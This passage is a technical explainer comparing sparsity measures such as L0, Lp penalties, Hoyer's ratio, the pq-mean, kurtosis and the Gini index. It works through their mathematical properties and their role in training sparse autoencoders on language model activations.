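Noise spoils all three counts by turning zeros into small nonzero values. Hurley and Rickard therefore include a thresholded version, which counts every entry no larger than a cutoff $\epsilon$ as zero. Scaling fails because the cutoff is an absolute number. With $\epsilon = 1.5$, $[0,1,3,5]$ has two small entries, but twice that vector, $[0,2,6,10]$, has one. A Robin Hood transfer can also raise the thresholded count, which never happens with the plain count. Turning $[0,1,3,5]$ into $[0,2,3,4]$ lowers the thresholded count from 2 to 1 if $\epsilon$ is 1.5, but raises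 it from 3 to 4 if $\epsilon$ is 4.5, because the transfer pulls the largest entry below the cutoff. A cutoff set as a fraction of the largest entry would restore Scaling. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative cutoff of this kind on columns. It treats a latent as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction of the latent's highest value in the data, and the fractions that work best are usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

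### The tanh and log penalties

Two other measures in the comparison imitate L0 with smooth functions:

$$-\sum_j \tanh\big((a c_j)^b\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\sum_j \log(1 + c_j^2),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a large entry contributes almost exactly 1, as it does to L0. With $a = b = 1$, $[0,1,3,5]$ scores −2.76 and $[0,2,3,4]$ scores −2.96, so the transfer lowers the score as it should. Doubling the first vector also gives −2.96, so Scaling fails.

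Hurley and Rickard state that the tanh measure satisfies Robin Hood for every positive $b$, but it does so only up to $b = 1$. Their proof omits a factor when it differentiates $(ac)^b$, and for larger $b$ that factor reverses the result on small entries. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, moving 0.1 from the larger entry of $[0.1, 0.5]$ to the smaller gives $[0.2, 0.4]$ and raises the score from −0.255 to −0.199.

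The log measure has the same weakness, and this time the paper reports it. On the usual pair, the measure correctly falls from −6.25 to −6.75. But $\log(1+c^2)$ curves upward below $c = 1$ and downward above it, so making entries below 1 more even raises the score. The paper's counterexample moves 0.01 from the 1 to the 0.3 in $[0.3, 1, 2]$, and the score rises. If we multiply every entry by ten first, the corresponding transfer lowers the score. Whether the log measure satisfies Robin Hood on a given vector therefore depends on the units, which is another drawback of lacking Scaling.

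The log penalty predates the six-property comparison. *Representation Learning* (2012), a survey of neural network methods, traces it to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse coding. The survey reports that few papers on sparse autoencoders used L1 at the time, even though it was the natural choice in sparse coding. Several instead pushed each unit's average activation toward a fixed target such as 0.05, which controls the columns of the activation table (one unit across all inputs) rather than the rows (all units on one input).

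### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

By 2023 L1 had become the standard penalty for SAEs on language models. Training minimised

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against reconstruction. L1 has one clear advantage over the rest of the family: it is the smallest $p$ for which the penalty is convex. With the dictionary held fixed, gradient descent on a convex loss can't get stuck in a local optimum.

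L1 gives $[0,1,3,5]$ and $[0,2,3,4]$ the same value, but minimizing it still produces sparse codes because of the geometry of the dictionary. In the earlier toy dictionary of two perpendicular directions and their diagonal, the codes $[1,1,0]$, $[0,0,1.41]$ and $[0.5,0.5,0.71]$ represent the same input and have L1 values of 2, 1.41 and 1.71. The one-latent code has the lowest L1 because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides combined. This works only if the directions have equal length. If we halve the length of the diagonal direction, its latent needs an activation of 2.83, and $[1,1,0]$ now has the lowest L1, although the one-latent code still has the lowest L0.

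Training can exploit this dependence on length. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up reduces L1 by any factor without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Early SAEs prevented this by fixing the length of every dictionary direction at 1. A later version of the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, which also prevents it.

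Neither fix prevents shrinkage. Suppose one latent has a direction of length 1 and the input is exactly $g$ times that direction. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss is

$$(g - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which is smallest at $f = g - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $g$ is below $\lambda/2$. The right answer was $g$. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, give the same result as $g - cd/2$, where $c$ is the penalty coefficient and $d$ is the number of entries in the activation vector. (Averaging the squared error over those entries produces the factor $d$.) Every active latent loses the same constant amount, and a feature weaker than that amount disappears.

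We can repeat the calculation for other values of $p$ by replacing $\lambda f$ with $\lambda f^p$. In the table below, we use a different $\lambda$ for each $p$ so that every penalty removes features weaker than 1.

| True activation $g$ | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with L1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Learned with $p = 1/2$ | 0 | 1.80 | 4.88 | 9.91 |
| Learned with L0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

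All three penalties set values below a cutoff to zero, but they shrink the remaining values by different amounts. L1 shrinks each by 1, $p = 1/2$ shrinks larger values less, and L0 leaves them unchanged. *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the cutoff from a penalty with $p$ below 1 to decide which parts of a small add-on to a language model to keep.

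The lack of Scaling explains the shrinkage. Multiplying a whole code by $t$ multiplies the sum of $p$-th powers by $t^p$, so shrinking every activation by 1% lowers the penalty by about $p$ percent. Near the best reconstruction, such a small change barely affects the error, because the error is flat at its minimum. Shrinking the code slightly from there therefore always lowers the total loss, unless $p$ is 0. Satisfying Robin Hood does not prevent this, since the penalty at $p = 1/2$ satisfies it strictly and still shrinks activations. A penalty that satisfied Scaling would not favor shrinking the code as a whole, though it could still distort the relative sizes of the activations.

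Shrinkage also affects other sparsity scores. Subtracting 1 from each active latent turns $[10,5,2]$ into $[9,4,1]$, which raises the largest latent's share of the total from 59% to 64%. This is Rising Tide in reverse, so any measure that satisfies strict Robin Hood and Scaling gives the shrunken code a higher sparsity score, even though the same three latents are active. Comparing the concentration of an L1-trained SAE with that of an SAE without shrinkage would therefore be biased towards the L1-trained one.

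To measure shrinkage in real SAEs, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, find the number $\gamma$ for which dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ brings it closest to the original on average. This works out to

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}.$$

An SAE without shrinkage has $\gamma = 1$, and lower values mean that the reconstructions are too small. Comparing the lengths of $\hat{x}$ and $x$ directly would not isolate shrinkage, because an imperfect but unbiased reconstruction is also shorter than the original on average. In 2024 experiments on a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B, L1-trained SAEs had $\gamma$ below 1, and raising the penalty to get sparser codes lowered it further.

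### Training without shrinkage

Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but apply it to values that the main reconstruction does not use. One encoder path determines which latents are active, and a second estimates the size of their activations. The penalty applies only to the first path. An extra loss term keeps that path's outputs informative by training them to reconstruct the input by themselves through a frozen copy of the decoder. In the one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found $\gamma$ close to 1 for the gated design. At many of the sites they tested, gated SAEs needed half the L0 of ordinary ones for comparable reconstruction. To make the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% wider dictionaries, because a gated SAE takes about 50% more compute to train.

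Removing the shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this gain. In one experiment, they froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated SAE. They argue that the L1 penalty also makes the SAE learn worse directions, which enlarging the activations afterwards can't fix.

Another approach is to lower $p$ toward 0, bringing the penalty closer to L0. A penalty with low $p$ shrinks activations less, but it is not convex, and early experiments by Karvonen and colleagues suggested that training with it from the start gets stuck in local optima. Their 2024 method, p-annealing, starts at $p = 1$ and later lowers $p$ steadily to 0.2. They had to adjust the coefficient $\lambda$ as $p$ fell, because the same activations give a different total at each $p$. An activation of 0.01 contributes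 0.01 at $p = 1$ but about 0.4 at $p = 0.2$, while the contribution of an activation of 100 falls from 100 to about 2.5. Because the penalty lacks the Scaling property, whether a lower $p$ makes it stronger depends on the units.

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on models that play chess and Othello, where they could check whether latents matched known facts about the board, such as a knight on f3. Annealed SAEs recovered these facts about as well as gated SAEs and better than SAEs with a constant L1 penalty. Annealing also reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did, although more shrinkage remained for Othello ($\gamma$ around 0.80) than for chess (0.98). Gated SAEs sometimes preserved the game model's ability to predict moves better than annealed SAEs did.

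Low-$p$ penalties are still in use. *Aligned Training* (2026) applies p-annealing to Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and finds that only about 73% of the latents stay alive. Almost all of them stay alive when p-annealing is combined with a method that keeps encoder and decoder directions aligned. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, lowers $p$ linearly from 2 to 0.4 over the whole run, because optimisation is easier at high $p$. For the first 62.5% of training, $p$ is above 1, so the penalty is lower for even vectors than for concentrated ones with the same total. A log-based penalty is another option. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) finds that it clearly separates active from inactive latents on images of handwritten digits, while L1 does not.

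JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0 itself, which requires a way around its zero derivative. A latent is active when its pre-activation, the encoder's value before any cutoff, exceeds its threshold $\theta$. *Jumping Ahead* shows that the loss averaged over all inputs changes smoothly with $\theta$, even though L0 on a single batch changes only in jumps. Raising $\theta$ slightly turns the latent off on the few inputs where its pre-activation was just above the threshold. The slope of the expected loss is

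$$(B - \lambda)\,q(\theta),$$

where $q(\theta)$ is how densely pre-activations fall at the threshold, $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent, and $B$ is how much reconstruction error the latent saves there on average. The threshold should rise when the latent saves less than it costs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the pre-activations that land in a narrow window around $\theta$. If the window is too narrow the estimate is noisy, and if it is too wide the estimate is biased.

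In this design the sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained only to improve reconstruction, so the penalty does not push them toward smaller activations. On Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed better than gated SAEs at the same L0 and at least as well as TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs, but these were never more than 0.06% of the dictionary. Google used the method for *Gemma Scope* (2024), its first large open release of SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trains its JumpReLU SAEs with the same kind of windowed gradient.

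TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty that could shrink activations. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested for shrinkage by freezing which latents were active and then choosing the activation values that best reconstructed the input. The activations grew on average in L1-trained SAEs, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two types, which is consistent with the gated experiment's evidence that shrinkage is one of several drawbacks of L1.

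Gao and colleagues think that giving every token exactly $k$ latents is probably not optimal and would rather constrain the average number. BatchTopK, one of the two designs in *Sparse but Wrong*, does this by choosing the largest values across a whole batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU can also be trained toward an average by penalizing the squared relative distance from a target L0, but the resulting L0 may miss the target. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), adding noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256 lowered their L0 to 122 in one run and 203 in another. At a different noise level, L0 exceeded the target by 30%. The paper had to restrict its comparison to runs with L0 between 240 and 320 to separate the effect of noise from the effect of sparsity.

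L1-trained SAEs are now used mainly for comparison. Yin and colleagues include them as baselines alongside JumpReLU and TopK. L0 has become less informative about individual codes as designs that set it directly have spread. In a TopK SAE with $k = 50$, a code with nearly all its activation in one latent has the same L0 as a code with 50 equal activations. One can still plot the SAE's L0 against its reconstruction error, but reliably distinguishing those two codes requires a measure that satisfies strict Robin Hood.

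## Hoyer's ratio and other ratios of norms

None of the Lp measures satisfies both strict Robin Hood and Scaling, but some ratios of two norms do. Doubling a vector doubles both its L1 and L2 norms, so their ratio stays the same. This holds for any positive factor and any two values of $p$, so every such ratio satisfies Scaling.

### L2/L1

The simplest example is

$$\frac{L_2}{L_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

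The ratio $L_2/L_1$ equals 1 for a one-hot vector and $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a vector of $N$ equal entries, so a higher value means a sparser vector. It satisfies Robin Hood because moving $\alpha$ from a larger entry $a$ to a smaller entry $b$ doesn't change the L1 norm and lowers the sum of squares by $2\alpha(a - b - \alpha)$, which is positive for every transfer that Robin Hood allows. For example, the ratio falls from 0.657 for $[0,1,3,5]$ to 0.598 for $[0,2,3,4]$.

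Hurley and Rickard were wrong in 2008 to report that L2/L1 fails Rising Tide, because it satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling, which together imply Rising Tide. In their own test of the property, going from $[1,3,5]$ to $[1.5,3.5,5.5]$ lowers L2/L1 from 0.657 to 0.637, as Rising Tide requires.

The mistake is in the algebra. Write $s_1$ for the sum of the entries and $s_2$ for the sum of their squares. After we add $\alpha$ to every entry, these become $s_1 + N\alpha$ and $s_2 + 2\alpha s_1 + N\alpha^2$. The score falls if

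$$\frac{s_2 + 2\alpha s_1 + N\alpha^2}{(s_1 + N\alpha)^2} < \frac{s_2}{s_1^2},$$

and cross-multiplying reduces this to

$$\alpha\,(2s_1 + N\alpha)\,(N s_2 - s_1^2) > 0.$$

The first two factors are positive. The third is positive because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of the entries is at most $N$ times the sum of their squares. The two are equal only when all the entries are equal, which Rising Tide excludes. For $[1,3,5]$, the square of the sum is 81 and $N$ times the sum of the squares is 105.

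Hurley and Rickard start from the same inequality but rearrange it incorrectly, so they require $\alpha$ to be smaller than a negative number and conclude that L2/L1 fails Rising Tide. A few pages later they use Cauchy–Schwarz to prove that Hoyer's measure satisfies it. These results can't both be right, because Hoyer's measure is an increasing function of L2/L1 for vectors with a fixed number of entries, and adding a constant to every entry doesn't change that number.

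The 2009 journal version of the comparison adds the pq-mean, a ratio of norms adjusted for vector length. Hurley and Rickard credit both it and the Gini index with all six properties. They state the result for the pq-mean with $p \le 1$ and $q > 1$, which includes $p = 1$ and $q = 2$. With those values, the pq-mean ranks vectors of equal length exactly as L2/L1 does. The journal abstract doesn't mention a correction for L2/L1, but the six-property result implies one.

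### Hoyer's ratio

Patrik Hoyer, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, needed a sparsity measure for non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates a table of non-negative data, such as a collection of images, by adding together a small set of non-negative building blocks in different amounts. The results are often sparse, but only as a side effect. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, wanted the user to be able to choose how sparse they are. That called for a scale with fixed endpoints: 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. His measure is

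$$\text{Hoyer}(c) = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1} = 1 - \frac{L_1/L_2 - 1}{\sqrt{N} - 1}.$$

The ratio $L_1/L_2$ runs from 1 for a one-hot vector to $\sqrt{N}$ for equal entries, and the formula rescales that range to run from 1 to 0. The score is undefined for a vector with only one entry, since it is both one-hot and perfectly even.

The formula makes it easy to impose a target sparseness. With $N = 4$ and L2 fixed at 1, a sparseness of 0.8 requires L1 to be 1.2. Hoyer's algorithm repeatedly moves each constrained vector to the nearest non-negative vector with the required L1 and L2. On a set of poorly aligned face photographs, the standard method learned building blocks that each covered a whole face. When the blocks were required to have a sparseness of 0.75, they covered localized parts of the face instead.

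For $[0,1,3,5]$, L1/L2 is $9/\sqrt{35} \approx 1.521$, so the score is $(2 - 1.521)/(2 - 1) = 0.479$. Joining the vector to a copy of itself doubles L1 to 18 and multiplies L2 by $\sqrt{2}$, so L1/L2 rises to 2.151. The new length is 8, and the score is

$$\frac{2.828 - 2.151}{2.828 - 1} = 0.370.$$

The scores differ, so Hoyer's measure fails Cloning. As the number of copies of $[0,1,3,5]$ grows, the score approaches 0.239. Hurley and Rickard report that the measure fails only this property, and they rank it a close second to the Gini index.

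### Babies and a fixed top score

Appending a zero changes neither L1 nor L2 but raises $\sqrt{N}$, so Hoyer's measure usually rises. For $[0,1,3,5]$ it goes from 0.479 to 0.578. The exception is a one-hot vector such as $[0,5]$, where L1/L2 is 1 and the score is 1 at any length, so Babies holds only weakly. Hurley and Rickard mark Babies as obviously satisfied and do not mention this exception.

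Any measure that gives every one-hot vector the same top score violates Babies as written. Appending a zero to a one-hot vector produces another one-hot vector, and strict Babies requires the longer one to score higher.

Such a measure also can't satisfy both Robin Hood and Cloning. Cloning requires $[0,1]$ and $[0,0,1,1]$ to score the same. Robin Hood requires $[0,0,0,2]$ to score higher than $[0,0,1,1]$, because moving 1 from the 2 to a zero turns $[0,0,0,2]$ into $[0,0,1,1]$. Together they require $[0,0,0,2]$ to score higher than $[0,1]$, but both vectors are one-hot, so a fixed maximum gives them the same score. Hoyer's measure satisfies Robin Hood, so his choice of a fixed maximum ruled out Cloning.

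Hurley and Rickard want a measure to satisfy Babies and also to give the sparsest case a score of 1. They list the score of 1 among the useful qualities of a measure and say that the Gini index has all of these qualities. But the Gini index of a one-hot vector is $1 - 1/N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows without reaching it. Babies requires the score to rise when a zero is appended, which would be impossible if a one-hot vector already had the maximum score of 1.

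The better behavior depends on what the vector's length means. If the length only reflects how the data were recorded, a fixed top score makes sense, because a vector with a single active entry is as sparse as it can be. If every entry represents something that could have been active, one active entry out of a million is more concentrated than one out of two.

### The pq-mean

The pq-mean keeps the ratio but replaces each norm with an average. For a positive number $p$, define the power mean

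$$M_p(c) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j c_j^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

$M_1$ is the ordinary average and $M_2$ is the root mean square. The sparsity score is then

$$S_{p,q}(c) = 1 - \frac{M_p(c)}{M_q(c)} = 1 - N^{1/q - 1/p}\,\frac{\|c\|_p}{\|c\|_q},$$

with $p \le 1 \le q$ and $p \ne q$. This is the form that Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, call the PQ Index. In their introduction they present it as the first measure based on norms to satisfy all six properties, though they later acknowledge that Hurley and Rickard had proved this for $q$ above 1. Their proof also covers $q = 1$ with $p$ below 1, which includes the setting they use for most of their experiments, $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1$.

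Only three of the properties need a direct proof:

- **Scaling.** Multiplying the vector by a positive number multiplies both means by that number, so their ratio doesn't change.
- **Cloning.** Every value appears twice as often among twice as many entries, so neither mean changes.
- **Robin Hood.** As with the Lp measures, a transfer raises the sum of powers if the exponent is below 1, lowers it if the exponent is above 1, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 1. Since $p$ and $q$ differ, at least one of the sums must change. The ratio $M_p/M_q$ therefore rises, and the score falls.

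Rising Tide, Bill Gates and Babies follow from these three, so Diao and colleagues did not need to prove Rising Tide separately. They also show that some vectors violate Robin Hood if $p$ and $q$ are both below 1 or both above it, so the two must lie on opposite sides of 1 or one of them must equal 1. In *On the Building Blocks of Sparsity Measures*, Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2022) make the broader claim that measures satisfying proper sparsity axioms can only be built from vector norms.

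The pq-mean differs from a plain ratio of norms in its length factor, $N^{1/q-1/p}$. The table compares the measures in this section, using $p = 1$ and $q = 2$ for the pq-mean. Kurtosis, in the last row, is another ratio of norms.

| Measure | $[0,1,3,5]$ | After the transfer to $[0,2,3,4]$ | Joined to a copy of itself | With a zero appended | One-hot, length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2/L1 | 0.657 | 0.598 | 0.465 | 0.657 | 1 |
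| Hoyer | 0.479 | 0.329 | 0.370 | 0.578 | 1 |
| pq-mean | 0.239 | 0.164 | 0.239 | 0.320 | 0.5 |
| Kurtosis | 0.577 | 0.420 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 1 |

With these settings the length factor is $1/\sqrt{N}$. Cloning the vector multiplies L1/L2 by $\sqrt{2}$ and divides the length factor by $\sqrt{2}$, so the score doesn't change and Cloning holds. Appending a zero shrinks the length factor but leaves L1/L2 the same, so the score rises and Babies holds. For $k$ equal nonzero entries out of $N$, the score is $1 - \sqrt{k/N}$, so it depends on the share of entries that are active rather than their number.

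The highest possible pq-mean at length $N$ is $1 - 1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.5 for four entries and 0.9 for a hundred. Dividing the pq-mean by this maximum gives Hoyer's measure. Every one-hot vector then scores 1, but the measure no longer satisfies Cloning, or strict Babies for one-hot vectors. Cloning a long vector still hardly changes its Hoyer score, because the maximum is already close to 1 (0.992 at a length of 16,384) and dividing by it changes little.

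Each choice of $p$ and $q$ gives a different pq-mean, and these measures can disagree when Lorenz curves cross. With $q = 1$ and $p = 1/2$, the vector $u = [97,1,1,1]$ scores 0.587 and $v = [50,50,0,0]$ scores 0.5, so $u$ counts as sparser. Lowering $p$ to $1/4$ raises the score of $u$ to 0.778 and that of $v$ to 0.875, so $v$ counts as sparser. As $p$ falls, the measure gives more weight to whether an entry is zero and less to how large it is. Anyone reporting a pq-mean score therefore has to state $p$ and $q$.

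Diao and colleagues use the measure to decide how many weights to remove from a neural network. They derive a lower bound on the number to keep, which is $N(1 - S)$ for $p = 1/2$, $q = 1$ and their simplest setting. With a score of 0.3, at most 30% of the weights can be removed. They prune and retrain in rounds, scoring only the remaining weights. The vector therefore gets shorter each round, and the length factor keeps the scores comparable.

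Leaving out the removed weights itself lowers the score, because dropping a zero makes a vector less sparse under Babies. For example, dropping the zero from $[0,1,3,5]$ lowers the score from 0.239 to 0.122 (with $p = 1$ and $q = 2$). Diao and colleagues report that in their experiments on image classifiers, the index first fell as pruning removed redundant weights, then rose as the network began to underfit, and fell again as performance collapsed. They say this pattern still lacks a theoretical justification.

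### Kurtosis

Statisticians use kurtosis to describe how peaked a distribution is. The version in Hurley and Rickard's comparison is

$$\kappa_4(c) = \frac{\sum_j c_j^4}{\big(\sum_j c_j^2\big)^2},$$

which is the fourth power of L4/L2. It satisfies Scaling like any other ratio of norms, but both exponents are above 1, so by Diao and colleagues' result it must violate Robin Hood somewhere.

Kurtosis can rise when a vector becomes more even. Hurley and Rickard found an example in $[0.3, 1, 2]$. Moving 0.01 from the 1 to the 0.3 gives $[0.31, 0.99, 2]$ and raises kurtosis from 0.6565 to 0.6586. The usual test pair doesn't reveal this problem, since kurtosis correctly falls from 0.577 to 0.420 between $[0,1,3,5]$ and $[0,2,3,4]$.

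Squaring causes this. Kurtosis depends on the entries only through their squares, and in terms of those squares it is just the square of L2/L1. The transfer preserves the sum of the entries but not the sum of their squares, which falls from 5.09 to 5.076. The entry at 2 took no part in the transfer, but its share of the squared total rises from 78.6% to 78.8%. This gain outweighs the evening out of the two smaller entries. In general, a tiny transfer from $a$ to $b$ raises kurtosis whenever

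$$a^2 + ab + b^2 < \frac{\sum_j c_j^4}{\sum_j c_j^2}.$$

In the example, the left side is 1.39 and the right side is 3.34. When a few entries dominate a vector, the condition holds for most pairs of small entries, so making those entries more equal raises the score.

Kurtosis would satisfy Robin Hood if transfers moved squared amounts, for the same reason that L2/L1 does. Hurley and Rickard's verdict on kurtosis therefore depends on whether the entries represent amplitudes or energies (squared amplitudes). They describe sparsity as the concentration of energy but apply their formulas to amplitudes.

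Kurtosis also barely changes until a vector is already very sparse. For $k$ equal nonzero entries it equals $1/k$. In a vector of 1,000 equal entries, setting half of them to zero raises kurtosis only from 0.001 to 0.002, while Hoyer's measure rises from 0 to 0.30. Going from two nonzero entries to one raises kurtosis from 0.5 to 1. Hurley and Rickard saw this pattern in an experiment with random vectors of zeros and ones, and they warn that it gives an optimizer little indication of progress.

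### Hoyer's ratio as a training penalty

Two papers on bilinear autoencoders use Hoyer's ratio to train a network rather than to evaluate one. In a bilinear autoencoder, each latent's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the input's entries or, in later variants, a combination of such products. The network learns to reconstruct all pairwise products of the input's entries instead of the entries themselves. The network has no cutoff that sets small activations to exactly zero, so sparsity has to come from a penalty.

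Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, object to L1 and similar penalties because these shrink activations and can produce dead latents. They instead penalize the Hoyer density,

$$\frac{L_1/L_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $n$ is the length of the vector. This is 1 minus Hoyer's measure, so 0 is the sparsest value.

The penalty applies to columns, so each latent has its own density. Multiplying one latent's activations by the same factor on every token leaves its density unchanged, so this kind of shrinkage does not lower the penalty. A penalty computed separately for each token would stay the same only if the whole code were scaled together, so shrinking a weak latent could still lower it. Hoyer's original constraint on the amounts of each building block also used the column axis, since it measured how rarely one block appears across the samples. He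 let the user choose what should be sparse. In his example, a doctor might expect each disease to be rare among patients but to cause many symptoms.

Even with scaling, the penalty changes the relative sizes of activations. Differentiating $L_1/L_2$ shows that the penalty pushes an entry down if it is below $L_2^2/L_1$ and up if it is above. For $[0,1,3,5]$ this threshold is about 3.9, so the 1 and the 3 shrink while the 5 grows. Applied to a column, the penalty suppresses a latent's weaker responses and strengthens its strongest ones.

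The formula in the 2025 paper uses the number of latents for $n$, although the vector has one entry per token. This only rescales the penalty, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the number of tokens instead. Dooms and Gauderis also state that a vector with $k$ nonzero entries has a density of at most $k/n$, but the maximum is close to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For example, 100 equal activations among 10,000 tokens give a density of 0.09, while $k/n$ is 0.01.

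On a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, Dooms and Gauderis lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error. For a single latent with equal activations, that would mean going from firing on about 36% of tokens to about 4%. Stronger penalties did increase the error, and even at the strongest setting about 2% of latents stayed dense. The bilinear autoencoders reconstructed the pairwise products better than a TopK SAE with $k = 50$ on most layers, but the SAE was trained to reconstruct the activations themselves, so Dooms and Gauderis had to convert its error first. They do not compare their penalty with L1, so their main reason for choosing it is untested.

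The 2026 version subtracts a learned offset from each latent's activations before computing the density. A latent with activations $[5,5,5,9]$ has a density of 0.92, but subtracting an offset of 5 gives $[0,0,0,4]$, which has a density of 0. This version doesn't satisfy Rising Tide, because the offset can absorb any constant added to every activation. That is deliberate, since the measure is meant to reward latents whose activations cluster around some value, even if that value isn't zero.

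Bilinear autoencoders trained with this penalty and 8,192 latents on Qwen3.5-0.8B again had lower error than a TopK baseline on most layers after a similar conversion. About 10% of the latents in one trained model were dense. The penalty's strength affected which latents the network learned. Individual latents agreed by just 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in penalty strength, but the spaces spanned by the latents agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar.

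## The Gini index

According to Hurley and Rickard, only the Gini index and the pq-mean satisfy all six properties. The Gini index weights each entry by its rank, while the pq-mean compares two averages of the entries. The index is named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, who described it in English in 1921, a year after Dalton's paper. Economists still use it to measure income inequality.

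### Definition

The Gini index is twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal, which is the Lorenz curve of a vector with equal entries. For $[0,1,3,5]$ the area under the curve is 0.264, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the index is $2 \times (0.5 - 0.264) = 0.472$.

Hurley and Rickard write the same quantity as a sum over the sorted entries $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, where $T$ is their total:

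$$G(c) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{T}\cdot\frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}.$$

The last fraction is a weight that depends only on rank. The entry at rank $k$ raises the Lorenz curve by half its share, on average, over its own step and by its full share over the $N - k$ steps that follow. With four entries the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. For $[0,2,3,4]$ the weighted sum is $(1.25 + 1.125 + 0.5)/9 = 0.319$, so the index is 0.361.

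Rearranging the sum gives a form that is easier to work with:

$$G(c) = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (2k - N - 1)\,c_{(k)}.$$

With four entries the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so $[0,1,3,5]$ scores $(-1 + 3 + 15)/36 = 17/36$, which is again 0.472. The differences between all six pairs of entries (1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 2) also add up to 17. The index therefore measures how far apart the entries are on average, relative to their total.

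Hurley and Rickard like the weighting because large entries get small weights, which keeps them from overwhelming the rest. A dominant entry still produces a high score. The vector $u = [97,1,1,1]$ scores 0.72 and $v = [50,50,0,0]$ scores 0.5, so $u$ is sparser by the Gini index.

### Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning

Suppose we move an amount $\alpha$ from the entry with rank $i$ to one with a lower rank $j$, and no ranks change. The two multipliers differ by $2(i - j)$, so the index falls by

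$$\frac{2\alpha\,(i - j)}{N\,T}.$$

Moving one unit from rank 4 to rank 2 changes $[0,1,3,5]$ to $[0,2,3,4]$. This lowers the index by $4/36 = 0.111$, from 0.472 to 0.361.

A larger transfer can change the ranks. Hurley and Rickard handle this by writing out the new rank of every entry and comparing the two sums term by term. A simpler method is to pause the transfer whenever one of the two entries ties with another. Tied entries can swap ranks without affecting the sum, so we can relabel them and continue. Each part of the transfer lowers the index, so Robin Hood holds strictly. For example, take $[1,2,10]$ and move 3 from the 10 to the 1. Moving the first unit gives $[2,2,9]$ and lowers the index by $4/39$. Moving the other two gives $[2,4,7]$ and lowers it by another $4/39$.

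Scaling holds because the formula uses only each entry's share of the total.

For Cloning, join $M$ copies of the vector. The copies of the entry with rank $k$ now have ranks $M(k-1)+1$ to $Mk$, and their average weight works out to $(N - k + \tfrac{1}{2})/N$, exactly the original weight. Together they also hold the original share of the total, so the sum does not change. In $[0,0,1,1,3,3,5,5]$, for instance, the two 5s have weights of 0.1875 and 0.0625, which average 0.125. This works only because of the $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in the formula. (The incomplete copy that Hurley and Rickard print as their test of Cloning, $[0,0,1,1,3,5]$, scores 0.567, so by that test even the Gini index would fail.)

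The other three properties follow from these three. For the Gini index we can also work out how much the score changes:

- **Rising Tide:** The multipliers add up to zero, so adding $\alpha$ to every entry changes only the total. This multiplies the index by $m/(m + \alpha)$, where $m$ is the mean. Adding 3 to each entry of $[1,3,5]$ halves the index, from 0.296 to 0.148.
- **Babies:** Appending a zero multiplies the index's distance from 1 by $N/(N+1)$. For $[0,1,3,5]$ the index rises from 0.472 to 0.578.
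- **Bill Gates:** Raising the largest entry moves the index toward $1 - 1/N$. Going from $[0,1,3,5]$ to $[0,1,3,20]$ raises it to 0.646, and the limit for four entries is 0.75.

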